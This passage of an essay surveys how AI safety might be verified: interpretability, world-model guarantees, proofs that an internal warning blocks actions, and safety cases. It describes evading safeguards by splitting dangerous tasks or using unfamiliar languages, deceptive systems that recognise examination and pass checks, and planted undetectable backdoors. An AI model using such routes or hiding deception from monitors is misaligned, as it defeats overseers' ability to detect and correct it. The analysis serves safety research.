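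Later research has automated some of this work. GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2, and VPD automatically finds parts of a language model. This weakens Shah's estimate, which was based on years of human labour. But GPT-4's labels were often wrong, and VPD's parts do not come with a worst-case guarantee. Sparse models are easier to read but take much more compute to train and run.

Shah also objected that abstractions leak, meaning that a simplified description hides details that sometimes matter. Programmers understand the code they write, and it still has bugs. When many descriptions build on one another, such errors could hide a dangerous behaviour. Filan suggested retraining each module to match its description more closely. He hoped that if developers did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system perform worse instead of failing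 catastrophically. Developers would need evidence of this in each case, because modules trained in similar ways may share errors, as the identical modules in the car chain did. Shah suggested replacing the module with its description if the description ran fast enough, but he guessed that this would work badly because good descriptions without leaks may not exist.

Shah found several other routes to safety more plausible, including laws against building powerful AI, restrictions on what a system can affect, and standard safety tests. Filan replied that transparency could support many of these. For example, researchers could train a small model that they expected to deceive people, then use its mechanism to show that the deception was not just a strange bug. Shah accepted most of these uses. They could be practical even if he is right about how much work a complete description of a frontier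 system would take, because they require much less than that.

### Guarantees about effects on the world

A different approach starts with the harm and works back to the system. In Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the goal is a quantitative guarantee made from three components:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
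2. A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model is the main addition to the kind of verification Filan's proposal would use. It is needed because "the car never hits an obstacle" is a claim about roads and brakes as well as a neural network. The guarantee also covers both the AI system and the hardware and software around it. Developers might therefore leave most of the network unexplained and prove that a simpler component always prevents unacceptable actions, much as the run-time monitor did for the taxiing aircraft.

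For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. If the car starts to react whenever a stationary obstacle is 35 metres away, this world model implies that it will stop in time.

On ice, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 110 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct about the model, but the real car would reach the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A cautious model could assume ice everywhere, but the car would then brake for obstacles 110 metres away even on a dry road. Switching between two models would require a sensor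 that reliably recognises ice, which brings back the problem of specifying perception.

The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The framework also lets developers weight several world models or specifications by probability to express doubt about the weather or the meaning of "harm", but the resulting limit is only as good as those probabilities.

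*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as a central example of this approach. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses the binary addition program that MIPS recovered from a small network to show how verification could work. The proof in that example covered only the program, not the network. Tegmark also argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative limits on its risks, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. This comparison supports requiring evidence before release more than it supports requiring proof, since drug regulators rely on trials with samples of patients.

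The most common criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about starting conditions. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading supporters of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

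The objection is strongest for systems that act through people. Whether a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question causes harm depends on who reads it, what they already know, what materials they can buy and what they want to do. No one has a model of these facts that could support a worst-case guarantee, and one built on cautious assumptions would rule out most chemistry answers.

The case for verified descriptions is weaker where a simple safe limit exists. Engineers don't need a complete theory of steel to build a reliable bridge, because they can test the material and allow a margin for error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, however, that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, a capable AI system pursuing a goal might also find the one situation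 that the world model left out.

Supporters of formal methods also reply that the methods' limited use so far is weak evidence about their future use. They argue that more powerful attackers will increase the need for proofs, and that AI systems that are better at mathematics will make proofs easier to find. Finding proofs more easily would help with the verifier, but it would not supply missing facts about the world.

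Others object that the proofs show less than is claimed for them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers "substantially over-claim". Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that safety through specified behaviour has fundamental theoretical limits. For example, Young claims that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, many practical cases could still be easy.

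### Proving that a safeguard cannot be bypassed

Some researchers would settle for a narrower guarantee about a mechanism inside the network. Engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser uses memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. Chip designers prove smaller parts correct and test the larger design with random simulations. For a language model, the equivalent might be a proof that a certain internal warning always blocks a certain action.

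Suppose that u is the strength of a model's signal to carry out a request, and g is a warning signal between 0 and 1. The network computes

output = ReLU(u − 10g)

If a verifier can prove that u never exceeds 8, the output is always zero when g is at least 0.8, so the warning blocks the action regardless of the request. If g is only 0.5, the output can still reach 3, so a partial warning might not block the action. The proof must also cover every other route to the output, because an undescribed connection could bypass the warning, just as the connection linked to the windscreen wipers bypassed the car's module.

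This kind of claim avoids several problems because it is structural, doesn't need a model of the outside world, and can be specified in one line. A sparse network would help, because developers could list every connection into the output. Current verifiers may still be unable to bound u in a large model over a realistic set of texts.

The proof also doesn't cover when the warning appears. If g stays at 0 for a dangerous request in an unfamiliar language, the model carries out the request even though the safeguard works as specified. A user might also split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces that never trigger the warning. Proving that g rises whenever a request is dangerous would require a formal definition of "dangerous", which is the original problem. The narrower proof is still useful, because developers who knew that the warning couldn't be bypassed could focus their tests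 on whether it appears.

### Deception that the tools might miss

Without a proof of safety, developers can still use interpretability as a check. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks developers can examine what a system has learned before releasing it and start again if they find something dangerous. The argument assumes that the system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

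An imperfect check can still reduce the risk. Suppose that one in ten trained systems is deceptive, and that the tools catch 90% of the deceptive ones and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 systems, 910 would pass, including 10 deceptive ones, so the share of deceptive systems would fall from 10% before the check to about 1.1% among those that passed. But if developers adjusted their training until the tools stopped finding anything, they might produce systems whose deception the tools can't detect, and the 90% detection rate would no longer apply.

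In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability alone will not reliably detect deception in advanced AI systems. Failing to find deception does not show that it is absent, especially when the tools leave part of the network unexplained. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the more ambitious long-term aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to hold up better as models change. Nanda's conclusion fits the present evidence better, since most descriptions of language models have passed only sampled tests. A worst-case proof would answer his objection for any property that developers could specify, but nobody can yet specify deception in general or prove its absence in advanced systems.

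Several checks are much stronger than one if their failures are independent. Two such checks that each miss one deceptive system in ten would together miss only one in 100. But if the system recognises when it is being examined, that same ability might let it pass both checks.

Checks also have a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls the training of certain networks can plant behaviour that no efficient method can detect without the secret trigger. This result concerns deliberate sabotage with cryptographic tools. It doesn't imply that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour, or that the networks developers actually train are impossible to understand.

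The theorem limits what a verifier could achieve against such sabotage. A sound verifier never certifies that a network with the planted behaviour is free of it. If it often certified the untouched version, its results would distinguish the two networks, contradicting the theorem. A sound, efficient verifier that sees only the finished weights must therefore almost always return "don't know" for both.

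Developers may have ways around this. ARC's plan to record structure during training would give the checker more than the finished weights. Filan suggests that developers deploy the reconstruction instead of the original. This might also help, since a network rebuilt from a readable description wouldn't contain a planted behaviour that the description left out. But the description would have to be good enough for the reconstruction to replace the original, and nobody has such a description for a large language model.

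### What developers can use as evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful systems to provide a safety case with quantitative guarantees. In 2024 they wrote that pre-release checks on frontier models relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. These methods can find faults but can't show that none remain. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had tested it for months.

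A safety case for a frontier model in late 2026 could not rest on proofs about described modules, because the existing proofs cover only small networks, artificial tasks or tiny regions around chosen inputs. A developer that accepted only such proofs would have to answer "don't know" to Filan's question about every frontier model.

Tests can support a claim about how often a system fails, but a weaker claim than they may seem to support. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were one in a million, and failures were independent, the car would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The conclusion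 would also hold only while conditions stayed the same, and other drivers might behave more aggressively once they got used to self-driving cars.

A proof about a module could be one premise in a safety case, alongside such tests. For the internal warning, developers might prove that a value of at least 0.8 always blocks the action, then test how often dangerous requests produce a value that high. If the warning reached 0.8 for 99% of the dangerous requests in a representative test, the safeguard would block about 99% of similar dangerous requests. The proof would remove doubt about what happens once the warning reaches 0.8, but developers would still need another defence against the remaining 1% and against requests unlike those in the test.
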